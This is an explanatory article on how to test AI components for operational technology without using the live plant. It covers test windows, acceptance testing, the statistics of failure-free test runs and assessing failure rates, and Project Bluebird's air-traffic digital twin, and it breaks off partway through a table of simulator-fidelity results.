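# Testing AI components in critical infrastructure without access to the live system

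## Why AI components cannot be tested on the running plant, and what is used instead

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes through equipment such as water pumps, power-grid breakers and chemical-plant valves. Operators have long used statistical models and fixed automation in these systems. They are now adding AI components, which are learned models or AI agents within a larger control, monitoring or decision-support system. Operators want to know how such a component will behave on the real plant before they rely on it, but they can rarely test it there. Most of the evidence therefore comes from substitutes, and its value depends on how well the substitute matches the plant.

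Engineers commonly describe OT with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. The AI uses in the table below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries.

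| Level | Equipment | An AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps | Source of the measurements that train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that open a valve or trip a breaker | A compact pre-trained model that detects local anomalies or helps hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room systems for one process or line | Early warning of equipment trouble |
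| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians (databases of past measurements) | Forecasts of when a machine will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Language models and agents that improve business processes |

The level makes a large difference to testing. A poor maintenance forecast at level 3 may lead someone to replace a part too early. A model at level 1 can act on the process directly, and CISA warns that problems with such active systems can escalate before operators notice them. Such a model works in a closed loop, meaning that its outputs change the process, which changes the measurements it receives next.

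### Why operators ration access

The most general obstacle is the need to keep the service running. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that many OT processes run continuously and that operators must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Even rebooting a component is usually unacceptable.

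Tests can also do damage. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a Sandia National Laboratories report, describes three that went wrong. On one network, testers ran a ping sweep, which only checks which addresses have a machine, and a robotic arm on standby swung about 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of reach. At a chip factory, a ping sweep hung a control system and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers. At a gas utility, consultants testing the office network strayed into the control network and locked it up, which stopped the utility from sending gas through its pipelines for four hours.

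None of these testers was trying to operate the plant. An AI component that controls a valve could do much more damage than a stray network packet. Some of that damage would be permanent, because a ruined wafer or a release of toxic gas cannot be reversed the way a server can be restored from a backup.

The incidents are more than twenty years old, and newer control equipment withstands scanning much better. But NIST estimates that OT components typically stay in service for 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office IT, so fragile equipment is replaced slowly. Duggan attributed the fragility to outdated processors, slow networks that test traffic can overwhelm, and programming errors that regular use never reveals. An AI component that issued commands in unfamiliar combinations might also expose such programming errors.

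Rules on changing the system cause further delay. Both the vendor and the operator need to test a software update thoroughly before installation, the system may need revalidation, and the installation has to wait for a scheduled outage. Support usually comes from a single vendor, and NIST notes that an operator can lose that support by installing third-party software without the vendor's approval. In some sectors, the law also restricts live trials.

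Vendors increasingly control the model too. They now build AI into OT devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners advise operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose what AI a product contains and let operators switch AI features off. Without such terms, an operator may be unable to inspect the model, or even to learn that it has changed since the last test.

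### Test windows

The remaining option is a test window, a limited period, such as a maintenance outage or an approved trial, in which the operator allows tests on the real system. Refuelling outages at nuclear plants are among the best documented. US reactors typically refuel every 18 to 24 months, and plants schedule upgrades and repairs for the same shutdown. *U.S. summer nuclear outages declined in 2024, returning to 2022 levels* (U.S. Energy Information Administration, 2024) gives an average refuelling outage of 38 days for 2023 and 34 days for the first seven months of 2024, when the longest lasted 59 days. *Fall 2025 recap* (Core Content, 2026), from an industry forum, gives an average of 36.4 days for the 22 outages of autumn 2025. Utilities had planned for 29.4 days, so tests have to compete for time with maintenance that is already running a week late on average.

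Engineers can check wiring, signals and displays during a refuelling outage. But the reactor is off, so if a component is meant to help run the plant at full power, they cannot test it under the conditions in which it will work.

Refineries stop less often. Most take all or part of the site offline every three to five years, for weeks or months, and planning often begins years ahead, according to *Refinery Turnarounds 101*, an explainer from AFPM, the industry's US trade association.

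A national grid cannot shut down for maintenance, so operators have to test the whole system with customers connected. Lithuania's operator, Litgrid, first ran the country's grid as an electrical island on Saturday 22 April 2023. The trial lasted ten hours, according to LRT's *Lithuania completes electricity grid test*. Litgrid said its preparations included a study of isolated operation, training for dispatchers and tests of the major power plants. The three Baltic states had a longer test window, about 29 hours, in February 2025. *In one heartbeat with Europe*, by the Latvian operator AST, reports that they left the Russian-controlled grid at 09:09 on 8 February. They joined the continental European grid at 14:05 the next day, according to ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators. On the first day, operators switched power plants on and off to observe the effect on the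 system. Enlit World reported that a unit of Lithuania's Elektrėnai plant also went offline unplanned, so the grid had to cope with a real fault as well as the staged ones, which most test windows of this length do not include.

When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced ERAM, its system for managing high-altitude air traffic, each centre began with live runs of four to eight hours on weekday overnight shifts, then moved to 48-hour weekend runs and finally to longer periods. The project's history, as told in the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in Program and Contract Management Contribute to ERAM Delays* (2012), shows the risk of relying on substitutes for live testing. The FAA had accepted the software even though tests at its Technical Center were limited and could not reproduce field conditions. In live use the system attached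 flight data to the wrong aircraft, and in late 2011 testers found a critical defect that had been in the code for at least a year. By 2012 the FAA expected to finish almost four years late. ERAM was conventional software and did not have the added difficulties of a learned model.

Operators also tend to schedule these windows for quiet times. Planned nuclear outages peak in spring and autumn, when electricity demand declines (Peterson, 2026, *Nuclear plants reported few outages in the first three weeks of January*). Refineries avoid the summer driving season, the FAA started at night, and both Baltic tests fell on a Saturday. This is prudent, but passing a test in such a window mostly shows how a component behaves when the system is under little strain.

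### Acceptance tests and the missing specification

Industry already has a routine for approving control systems before they take over a process. *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes the main steps. A factory acceptance test, typically at the vendor's premises, shows that the system meets its specification. A site acceptance test shows that the installation follows the applicable standards, specifications and instructions. A site integration test then checks that all the subsystems work together as specified. At a new plant, commissioning follows, first with water or inert substances and then with the real chemicals, before any production run. An AI component will often not go through this commissioning, because operators update existing systems far more often than they build new ones.

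All of these tests compare the system with a written document. This works well for a fixed controller. If the rule is to close a valve when the pressure passes a set value, an engineer can work out the right output for any input and check it. The IEC standard does not cover advanced process control, in which software uses a model to direct a process, and it leaves the validation of safety systems to another standard. A learned controller seems closer to advanced process control than to the simple loops for which the checklists work best, so an operator cannot just reuse the checklists.

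A learned model has no complete specification because its developers can describe the result they want but cannot write down the correct output for every input. In a fictional example from CISA and its partners, a model is meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and its success measures include a 25% reduction in downtime and a 15% decrease in maintenance costs. A factory test cannot check those figures because they would take months or years of operation to emerge. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a survey of test environments for AI, argues more generally that learned models inside control loops challenge verification methods that assume a fully specified controller.

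The model's behaviour comes from its training data, which is difficult to gather from plants. Measurements from scattered equipment are hard to collect in a uniform format, and safety-related edge cases are hard to capture at all. A well-run plant produces few records of serious faults, so both the model and testers who use the same records have few examples of the situations in which a mistake would do the most harm.

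A model may also drift, losing accuracy when incoming data stop resembling its training data, for instance after a change to the production process. CISA and its partners recommend updating models continuously with new OT data, which is hard to reconcile with the rules on change described above. If an operator retrained a model every three months at a reactor that refuels every 18 to 24 months, there would be six to eight versions between outages, and most would never be tested on the plant. Because a test result applies only to the version tested, the operator would have to justify extending it to the next version.

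Developers usually build randomness into language models' outputs, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and one correct answer is little evidence that the next will be correct. Language models can also fabricate plausible but false information. For this reason, CISA and its partners judge that operators should almost certainly not use them to make safety decisions in OT.

### The substitutes and their order

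The environments used in place of the plant differ in fidelity, meaning how closely they reproduce the features of the real system that matter for the intended use. The limits given here for the first four environments are based on Singh and colleagues.

- A simulator is a software model of a process in which testers can run a component in closed loop and repeat or vary a situation without risk. It needs calibration and a check against reality before its results can support a claim about a real plant.
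- A digital twin is a computer model of one particular system, kept in line with that system by its data. It lets engineers replay past operation and ask what would have happened otherwise, though the data connection may also give attackers a new way in.
- A testbed is a physical or partly physical replica of a plant or network, built for experiments. Its results apply to the hardware, software, workload and timing that it contains, and anyone who wants to generalise from them needs further evidence.
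- Hardware in the loop means connecting real controllers or devices to a simulated process. This shows whether real code and equipment work together in time, while the process itself remains a model.
- Shadow operation means running a component on live data while the operator records its outputs and nobody acts on them. The inputs are real, but the component has no effect on the plant.
- Staged deployment means giving a component more authority or a wider area step by step, with a condition to meet before each step.

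CISA and its partners recommend an order for some of these alternatives. Operators should begin with quick, low-fidelity tests on infrastructure designed for testing, or work with the vendor to understand its tests and what those depended on, such as a particular operating system version or protocol. As the component matures, they can move to more realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop. Virtualised controllers, which are software versions of the real devices, can speed this up where the physical effects do not need modelling. The component should enter production only after "sufficient testing in a non-production environment", and the agencies describe the move to production as additional testing too. In production, they advise limiting active control by AI unless a human is in the loop, and setting thresholds at which the system falls back to non-AI control.

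The order makes sense because it finds the easy faults early and puts the plant at risk last. But the guidance is voluntary, and the agencies never define "sufficient". They don't specify a number of runs or hours, a tolerable error rate, or how closely a test system has to match the plant. They also acknowledge that current international AI standards are written largly for IT, so an operator cannot simply borrow a threshold from those standards. Two operators could both follow the guidance, one with ten successful runs and the other with ten thousand. How strong the evidence is in each case is a statistical question.

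## Statistical theory: what a limited number of tests can prove

Ten successful runs rule out very little, because a component that fails one run in four still has a 6% chance of passing all ten. Ten thousand successful runs are much stronger evidence, and a short formula quantifies the difference.

Suppose a component fails each test with probability p, and no test affects another. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure probability of p or worse, an operator needs enough tests that a component this bad would have only a small chance, α, of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to α and solving for n gives:

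n = ln α / ln(1 − p)

The confidence level is 1 − α, usually set at 95%. At that level, it takes 2,995 tests without failure to show that the failure probability p is below 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb for small p, n tests without failure show that p is below about 3/n, so 10,000 tests give a limit of about 1 in 3,300. The rule is less accurate for ten tests, where the full formula gives a limit of about 1 in 4.

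The 95% confidence level means that a component with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the tests at most 5% of the time, which is not the same as a 95% chance that this particular component's failure rate is below the limit.

An operator with a 30-day outage and time for ten tests a day can run 300 tests. If all of them succeed, they support a failure probability of about 1 in 100. Reaching 1 in 1,000 at the same pace would take ten such outages, and ten refuelling outages at a US nuclear reactor span roughly 14 to 18 years. A single failure raises the number of tests needed to support a failure probability of p from about 3/p to about 4.7/p.

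### Continuous running and the IEC 61508 bands

The number of tests is a suitable measure for a component that acts only on demand, such as one that shuts down a process in an emergency. For a controller that adjusts a valve all day, the suitable measure is hours of operation. If its failure rate is a constant λ per hour, the probability of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on λ of about 3/T. The shortest period in the table, 840 hours, is the length of a trial of an AI controller at a chemical plant.

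| Running time without failure | Failure rate shown at 95% confidence | Equivalent to less than |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours | Below 0.0036 per hour | One failure in 280 hours |
| One year | Below 0.00034 per hour | One failure in 4 months |
| Four years | Below 0.000085 per hour | One failure in 16 months |

IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, provides a benchmark for these figures. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels by how often they may fail dangerously. Even the lowest level allows no more than one dangerous failure in ten demands, or in 100,000 hours of continuous operation, as *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains. The next table gives the upper limit on the failure rate at each level and the failure-free evidence that would support it at 95% confidence.

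| Level | Limit per demand | Tests needed | Limit in continuous operation | Running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million hours | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years |

Four years of flawless continuous control is therefore less than an eighth of the time needed for the lowest level. Yet the 300 tests from a single outage are just enough to reach the limit of level 2 for a function that acts on demand. This is because the on-demand bands apply to functions that the plant needs at most about once a year, so 300 tests are equivalent to at least 300 years of real demands. A continuous controller has to accumulate its hours on the live process in real time.

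These bands cover only dangerous failures of safety functions. An AI component that trims energy use does not have to meet one if something else keeps the process safe when the component errs. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at level 4, the highest level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

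### The 1993 arguments against relying on tests

In 1993 two pairs of researchers argued that statistical methods cannot overcome this difficulty. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, started from a typical aviation requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of about 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

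The requirement of no more than one failure in a billion hours is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That figure is for a single system, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

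Butler and Finelli then considered testing faster than real time, which helps when a system receives few inputs. If it receives one a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, which leaves no idle time to skip, and checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. An AI component that adjusts a plant continuously has the same problem.

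Another approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. For one program with published failure data, Butler and Finelli calculated that developers would have to remove 23 faults before the trend reached the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures reached by then after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130.

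Redundancy can make a system more reliable, but the gain is hard to prove because the components may not fail independently. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, vote on the answer, and fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than the assumption predicted, partly because some inputs are difficult for all programmers. Measuring how often highly reliable versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system. An operator who pairs an AI component with a conventional check should therefore not simply multiply their failure probabilities.

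Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a long clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, they derived the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 840 hours without a failure, such an observer should expect an even chance of a failure in the next 840 hours, and about a 9% chance of getting through a whole year without one.

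They also considered evidence from outside the tests, which helps when combined with testing, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. If a development method has succeeded on all of its first ten products, an observer who began with no knowledge of its success rate should still assign a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. Mathematical proofs can remove some doubts, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

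Both papers are about extreme requirements, and neither rules out showing a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the plant so that no single piece of software needs extreme reliability. They cited British nuclear guidance that barred assessors from assuming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant, which took this approach, the software-based primary protection had a target of 1 in 1,000 and the hardwired secondary system had a target of 1 in 10,000, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022). I think this arithmetic is the main reason to keep conventional protection alongside an AI component.

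### What prior evidence can add

Assessors usually know something about a component before they test it. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. The prior is the weak point, because few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and one chosen for convenience may be unintentionally optimistic.

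Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, for instance "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000". The assessor then considers every prior distribution consistent with that statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after testing.

The calculation is simple when there are no failures. Let a be the assessor's prior confidence that the component meets a strict target t, and let b be the looser limit that the assessor wants to claim. The worst prior puts probability a exactly at t and the rest just above b. After n tests without failure, a theorem of Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, then gives a confidence in b of at least:

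a(1 − t)^n / [a(1 − t)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the component's failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 needs 755 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The formula that uses no prior confidence requires 2,995 tests. With the same prior, the 300 tests from the outage would support a bound of about 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 100.

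Most of this saving comes from the prior. Someone who began with 95% confidence that the target was met would need no tests at all. With a weaker prior, CBI can require far more testing than an ordinary Bayesian calculation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares CBI with a calculation using the common uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. To predict with 99% confidence that the next 46 demands would succeed, the uniform prior required 4,602 clean tests. When the assessor committed to only a few features of that prior, CBI required between about 39,000 and 47,000.

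A safety claim should use the upper limit of the estimated failure rate rather than the average. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a uniform prior to estimate how often a vehicle's detection system fails, with 1,000 re-enactments of a rare traffic scenario on a test track. If the system succeeded in all 1,000, the average estimate would be about 1 in 1,000, but the 95% upper limit would be three times as high.

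Suitable prior evidence includes formal analysis of the code, a record of similar systems in service, and a development process with a good history. Learned components have little evidence of any of these kinds. Their weights are hard to analyze line by line, and good service records at comparable plants are still rare.

Assessors of AI components also can't use an argument available for simple conventional software. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how assurance work can justify some probability that a program has no faults. If an assessor is 99% sure of this, the chance of any failure is at most 1%, however long the program runs. Salako and Muhammad instead assume that a learned classifier always has some remaining error, and they cite pedestrian detectors that kept making mistakes even at the best performance achieved.

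Their 2026 study applies CBI to a learned safety monitor that decides whether an automated vehicle may proceed. They suggest that assessors base the prior on independent tests, robustness analyses and structured interviews with experts. This lets others inspect the judgement, but it cannot make up for missing evidence. For example, an AI vendor's general benchmark score would be a poor basis for 90% confidence that a component meets a rare-failure target at a particular plant.

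### When a clean record overstates the evidence

All of these calculations require tests that resemble real use, both in the demands they include and in how often each one occurs. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls the mix of demands in real use the operational profile and defines the failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of the demands on which the component fails.

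Suppose a grid component fails once in 10,000 decisions in calm weather and once in 50 in storms, and that 5% of decisions come during storms. Overall, it fails about once in 900 decisions. If it were tested 300 times on calm days, it would have a 97% chance of passing every test, and the results would show no sign of the storm problem. Operators schedule test windows for quiet periods, so the assumption that tests represent operating conditions is probably the one that plant tests violate most often.

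A language model can respond differently to inputs that a person would consider the same demand. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of a prompt without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by up to 76 percentage points. Testing a model on one wording of an alarm therefore does not show how it will respond to other wordings of the same alarm.

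Tests also need to be independent. If all ten tests in a day share the same weather, load and equipment condition, they may pass or fail together. In the worst case, the outage yields 30 independent results instead of 300, and the limit rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10.

Salako and Zhao studied an assessor who mostly believes that the tests are independent but allows a 5% chance that successes cluster. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long unbroken record could also mean that the tests are too easy or that failures are going unnoticed. More tests of the same kind cannot resolve this doubt, so the assessor has to investigate how the tests were chosen and checked.

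If testers notice only half of all failures, the limit supported by 300 apparently clean tests doubles to 2 failures in 100. Missed alarms are especially easy to overlook because nothing happens at the time. Unnecessary interventions are also hard to identify. If a component shuts a valve and the plant stays safe, someone still has to work out whether the plant would have stayed safe with the valve open.

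The log should also record the type of each failure, because a missed hazard may kill people, while an unnecessary shutdown costs money. Salako and Muhammad found that logs which only count failures can make a component look safer than detailed logs would, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. In one of their cases, an assessor who knew the type of a single failure could not justify any confidence in the claim, however many successes followed. An assessor with the same prior beliefs but only a failure count could regain confidence from later successes.

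### Why retraining can void earlier tests

The formulas treat the failure probability as a property of one unchanged component. Retraining changes a model's weights, and most outputs depend on many of the same weights, so an update that improves winter forecasts may alter decisions during a summer fault. Ordinary software has a version of this problem, and Littlewood and Strigini called the possible harm from a bad fix "unbounded". But engineers can often show which parts of a conventional program a fix leaves unchanged, which is much harder for a retrained network.

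If evidence from earlier versions does not carry over, each update resets the count of operating hours to zero. An operator who retrains every three months never has more than about 2,190 hours on one version. Even without a failure, that supports a limit of only one failure in about 730 hours, or one a month, and ten years of service on the same schedule would not improve that limit. An operator who needs a stronger claim from running time alone has to freeze the model for longer, and a frozen model may become outdated.

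Assessors can sometimes keep part of the old record, but they need to justify it. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that after a failure and a fix, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the fix changed nothing than to discard the record and start again. In Salako and Muhammad's comparison, one failure raises the total number of tests required under the uniform prior from 4,602 to 9,229. A team that restarted after failing its tenth test would stop after about 4,600.

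That approach assumes that the fix did not make the component worse. More recent CBI work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues lets an assessor apply evidence from the old version to the new one when the assessor can argue that the new version is an improvement. Higher average accuracy after retraining does not establish this, because a model can improve on common cases while getting worse on the rare ones that matter for safety.

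Leaving the protection system unchanged does not fully avoid the problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which considers automated vehicles, notes that changing the learned core also changes which failures the safety subsystem has to tolerate. A shutdown system that caught every mistake the old model made may have to catch different mistakes when a new model replaces it.

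Vendors as well as operators can make updates. For a language model service, Zhao counts the system prompt, retrieved documents, filters and request routing as part of the tested configuration, along with the weights. A vendor can therefore invalidate earlier test results without retraining the model.

### Estimating rare failures with importance sampling

Simulation removes the limit on test time, but estimating the probability of a rare failure still takes a lot of computation. With n independent runs, the relative standard error of an estimated failure probability p is about 1/√(np). To reduce that error to 10% for a one-in-a-million failure, testers need about 100 million runs. At one second each, that takes over three years on one processor.

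Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for the difference afterwards. Let f(x) be the probability of condition x in real operation and g(x) its probability in the simulated tests. Let I(x) equal 1 if the component fails and 0 if it does not. The estimate from n runs is:

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

The likelihood ratio, f/g, reduces the weight of each failure in proportion to how much the testers oversampled the condition that caused it. The estimate is correct on average for the simulated system as long as testers sample every condition that can cause a failure, because weighting cannot account for conditions they never sample.

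Suppose one decision in 10,000 occurs during a severe storm, and the component fails in 1% of storm decisions and never otherwise. The true failure probability is then one in a million. Testers who simulate storms in half their runs give each storm failure a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs they would expect 10,000 storms and 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate, the same as with 100 million ordinary runs.

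Researchers already use such methods to test automated vehicles. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need fully specified priors, detailed failure data or validated models. They need these because both f and I in the formula come from a model of the world. If severe storms are ten times as common as the testers assumed, the true failure probability is ten times the estimate. If the simulated storms are also too mild, and the component would fail in 10% of real ones, the true probability is 100 times the estimate, or 1 in 10,000. The testers would still report 1 in a million with a standard error of 10%, because the standard error measures only the scatter between simulated runs.

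## Experiments in a digital twin: AI agents for air traffic control

Testers who rely on simulated runs need evidence about the simulator as well as the component. Researchers in Project Bluebird, a British partnership, have published evidence about both their simulator and the AI agents they are testing to direct aircraft. The partners are NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control; the Alan Turing Institute, which specialises in data science and AI; and the University of Exeter. The team has more than 40 experts, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird* page.

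Testing an AI controller on live traffic would be dangerous, because pilots must follow a controller's instructions and one bad instruction can put two aircraft on a collision course. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that today's tools point out possible conflicts and predict flight paths but leave the choice of action to the controller. It attributes much of the slow progress towards automating that choice, after five decades of research, to academic studies that simplified the task to suit a chosen algorithm. The Bluebird team instead built a digital twin of real airspace and gave its agents an adapted version of the exam that trainee controllers take.

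### Recorded and simulated aircraft

The twin covers the airspace of the London Area Control Centre between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, where aircraft are mostly en route between airports. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin's data, which include records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. The records contain flight plans, controllers' instructions and radar positions about every six seconds. The twin also uses weather data and can connect to a live feed.

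Even operational records need correcting. For example, a controller may tell a pilot to descend when ready, but the system may log this as an order to descend now. A simulated aircraft that followed the log would descend too early. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking the original radio transmissions would take too long, so the team uses radar data to measure how long each pilot waited and relabels the instruction accordingly.

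The twin can replay this traffic with every aircraft following its recorded track, but replay alone cannot test an agent because recorded aircraft do not respond to new instructions. To test an agent, the user selects one or more sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers manage, and the twin simulates the aircraft that enter them. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded tracks.

An agent in a selected sector works in closed loop only within that sector, unless a person or another agent controls the neighbouring one. If the agent hands over an aircraft late or at the wrong height, the recorded traffic in the neighbouring sector will not adjust. A test of one sector can therefore miss problems that the agent causes in another.

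Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, count a model as a full digital twin only if it can also control the physical system. Bluebird's twin does not meet that definition, because it receives data from NATS but the agents' instructions reach only simulated aircraft. This is an advantage for testing, since an agent's mistakes cannot affect real aircraft.

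### The learned model of aircraft performance

Aircraft of the same type climb and descend differently. Controllers usually do not know an aircraft's mass or performance settings, and some pilots respond faster than others. The standard industry model, BADA, ignores this variation and gives one fixed profile for each type. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, maintains it. Leaving out a correction for air temperature, BADA calculates the rate of climb or descent from an energy balance:

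dh/dt = (F − D) × V / (m × g) × s

Here h is altitude, F is thrust, D is drag, V is true airspeed, m is the aircraft's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The factor s divides the available power between changing the aircraft's altitude and changing its speed.

The Bluebird team keeps this equation but replaces some of its fixed inputs with learned ones. In a descent, the drag at altitude h becomes:

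D(h) = μ(h) + Σ αᵢ × φᵢ(h)

The function μ(h) is the average the team inferred from past flights. Each φᵢ(h) is a typical pattern of deviation from that average, and the weight αᵢ determines how strongly a particular flight shows the pattern. The formula for airspeed has the same form. For each simulated aircraft, the twin draws a set of weights from a probability distribution based on past flights of that aircraft type, then solves the energy equation. Two Boeing 737s with the same instructions will therefore descend differently, though both descents satisfy the equation.

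This variation is useful for training as well as testing. Pepper and colleagues warn that a learning agent may memorise identical, noise-free flights and then do badly with real traffic. They also argue that a safety assessment has to include unlikely but plausible climb rates and response delays. The twin treats wind similarly, giving agents a forecast while the simulated aircraft fly through a "true" wind that the agents cannot see.

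The digital twin simulates the whole London area at about 10 times real time, a single sector at about 50 times, and the simplest scenarios at up to 200 times. At 50 times real time, a half-hour exercise takes 36 seconds and 3,000 exercises take 30 hours. By the formula in the previous section, 3,000 exercises without a failure would support the claim that the probability of failure is below about 1 in 1,000 per exercise. Computing time is therefore not the main obstacle. The result would still apply only to simulated traffic, and someone would have to decide what counts as a failure.

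### The argument that the twin is accurate enough

Keane and colleagues present the evidence for the twin as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to its supporting evidence and assumptions. Their top-level claim is that the twin has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses, which are training and testing agents in virtual versions of real sectors and of NATS's training exercises.

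Eleven narrower claims support the main claim. They fall into four groups, covering the data, the virtual environment, the prediction of flight paths and the connection to the agents. The team compares replayed flights with the source data and simulated flights with the replay, which helps to locate the cause of an error. For instance, if a simulated aircraft strays because the twin misrepresents an instruction, the team should not attribute the error to the performance model.

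The table gives the main thresholds, including two that apply to the agents.

| What the team checks | Evidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted path of a real flight | Average error against recorded flights | Smaller than BADA's |
| Variation among simulated flights | Statistical distance from recorded flights | None fixed |
| Copies of training exercises | Distance from paths in the college's simulator | 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet |
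| Scenarios written by a language model | Match with the requested traffic, routes and duration | 100% |
| Separation under an agent's control | Count of losses of separation | None at any time |
| An agent's other results | Comparison with experienced controllers | Statistical parity |

Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use. They present the assurance case as a map of the evidence the team must produce and the thresholds it must meet.

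Some of those thresholds are also weak, because a prediction can be better than BADA's and still be too inaccurate to test an agent. Pepper and colleagues compared both models with one week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in this airspace. The learned model's average error was 17 knots for airspeed, 27% lower than BADA's, and 566 feet per minute for rate of descent, 44% lower. A descent-rate error of that size lasting one minute would use up more than half of the 1,000 feet that controllers must keep between aircraft vertically.

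The test week began on 1 July 2019, and Keane and colleagues report that the model's training data covers July to September 2019. The comparison therefore does not show how well the model predicts flights in winter or several years later. Airlines may have changed their procedures or aircraft since 2019, so an operator would need to check the model against recent flights before using the twin to support claims about present-day traffic.

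A test environment needs to produce a realistic range of flights, but it does not have to predict each one exactly. In simulated and real descents of the 737-800, the share of flights that had finished descending within a given time differed by up to about 16 percentage points. The simulated descent times would need to shift by an average of 32 seconds to match the real ones. The team set no pass mark for these figures because BADA has only a single profile and so offers no benchmark for variation. For now, the researchers check whether the simulated and real distributions look similar and whether their model is improving.

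That may be adequate for developing agents. A safety claim depends more on the extremes, such as the slowest climb or the latest response, and two distributions can look alike overall but differ at the extremes. Keane and colleagues accept that operational use would require stricter thresholds, a search for failure modes, and measures of extreme cases as well as averages.

### Comparing one simulator with another

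The evidence from real flights has little direct bearing on the agents' exams. The exams took place in Medway, a fictional sector that NATS uses for training, and the simulated aircraft followed a copy of the training college's performance model instead of the learned model. The team therefore had to show that its copy matched the college's simulators.

Carvell and colleagues used logs of 46 runs by human trainees between November 2024 and June 2025. They gave the twin the same starting positions, wind and instructions as in each run, then compared the resulting flight paths with the recorded ones. College instructors had suggested that the paths should differ by no more than 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, because smaller differences were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict.

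| Exam exercise | Runs | Aircraft within limits | Average horizontal error | Average vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
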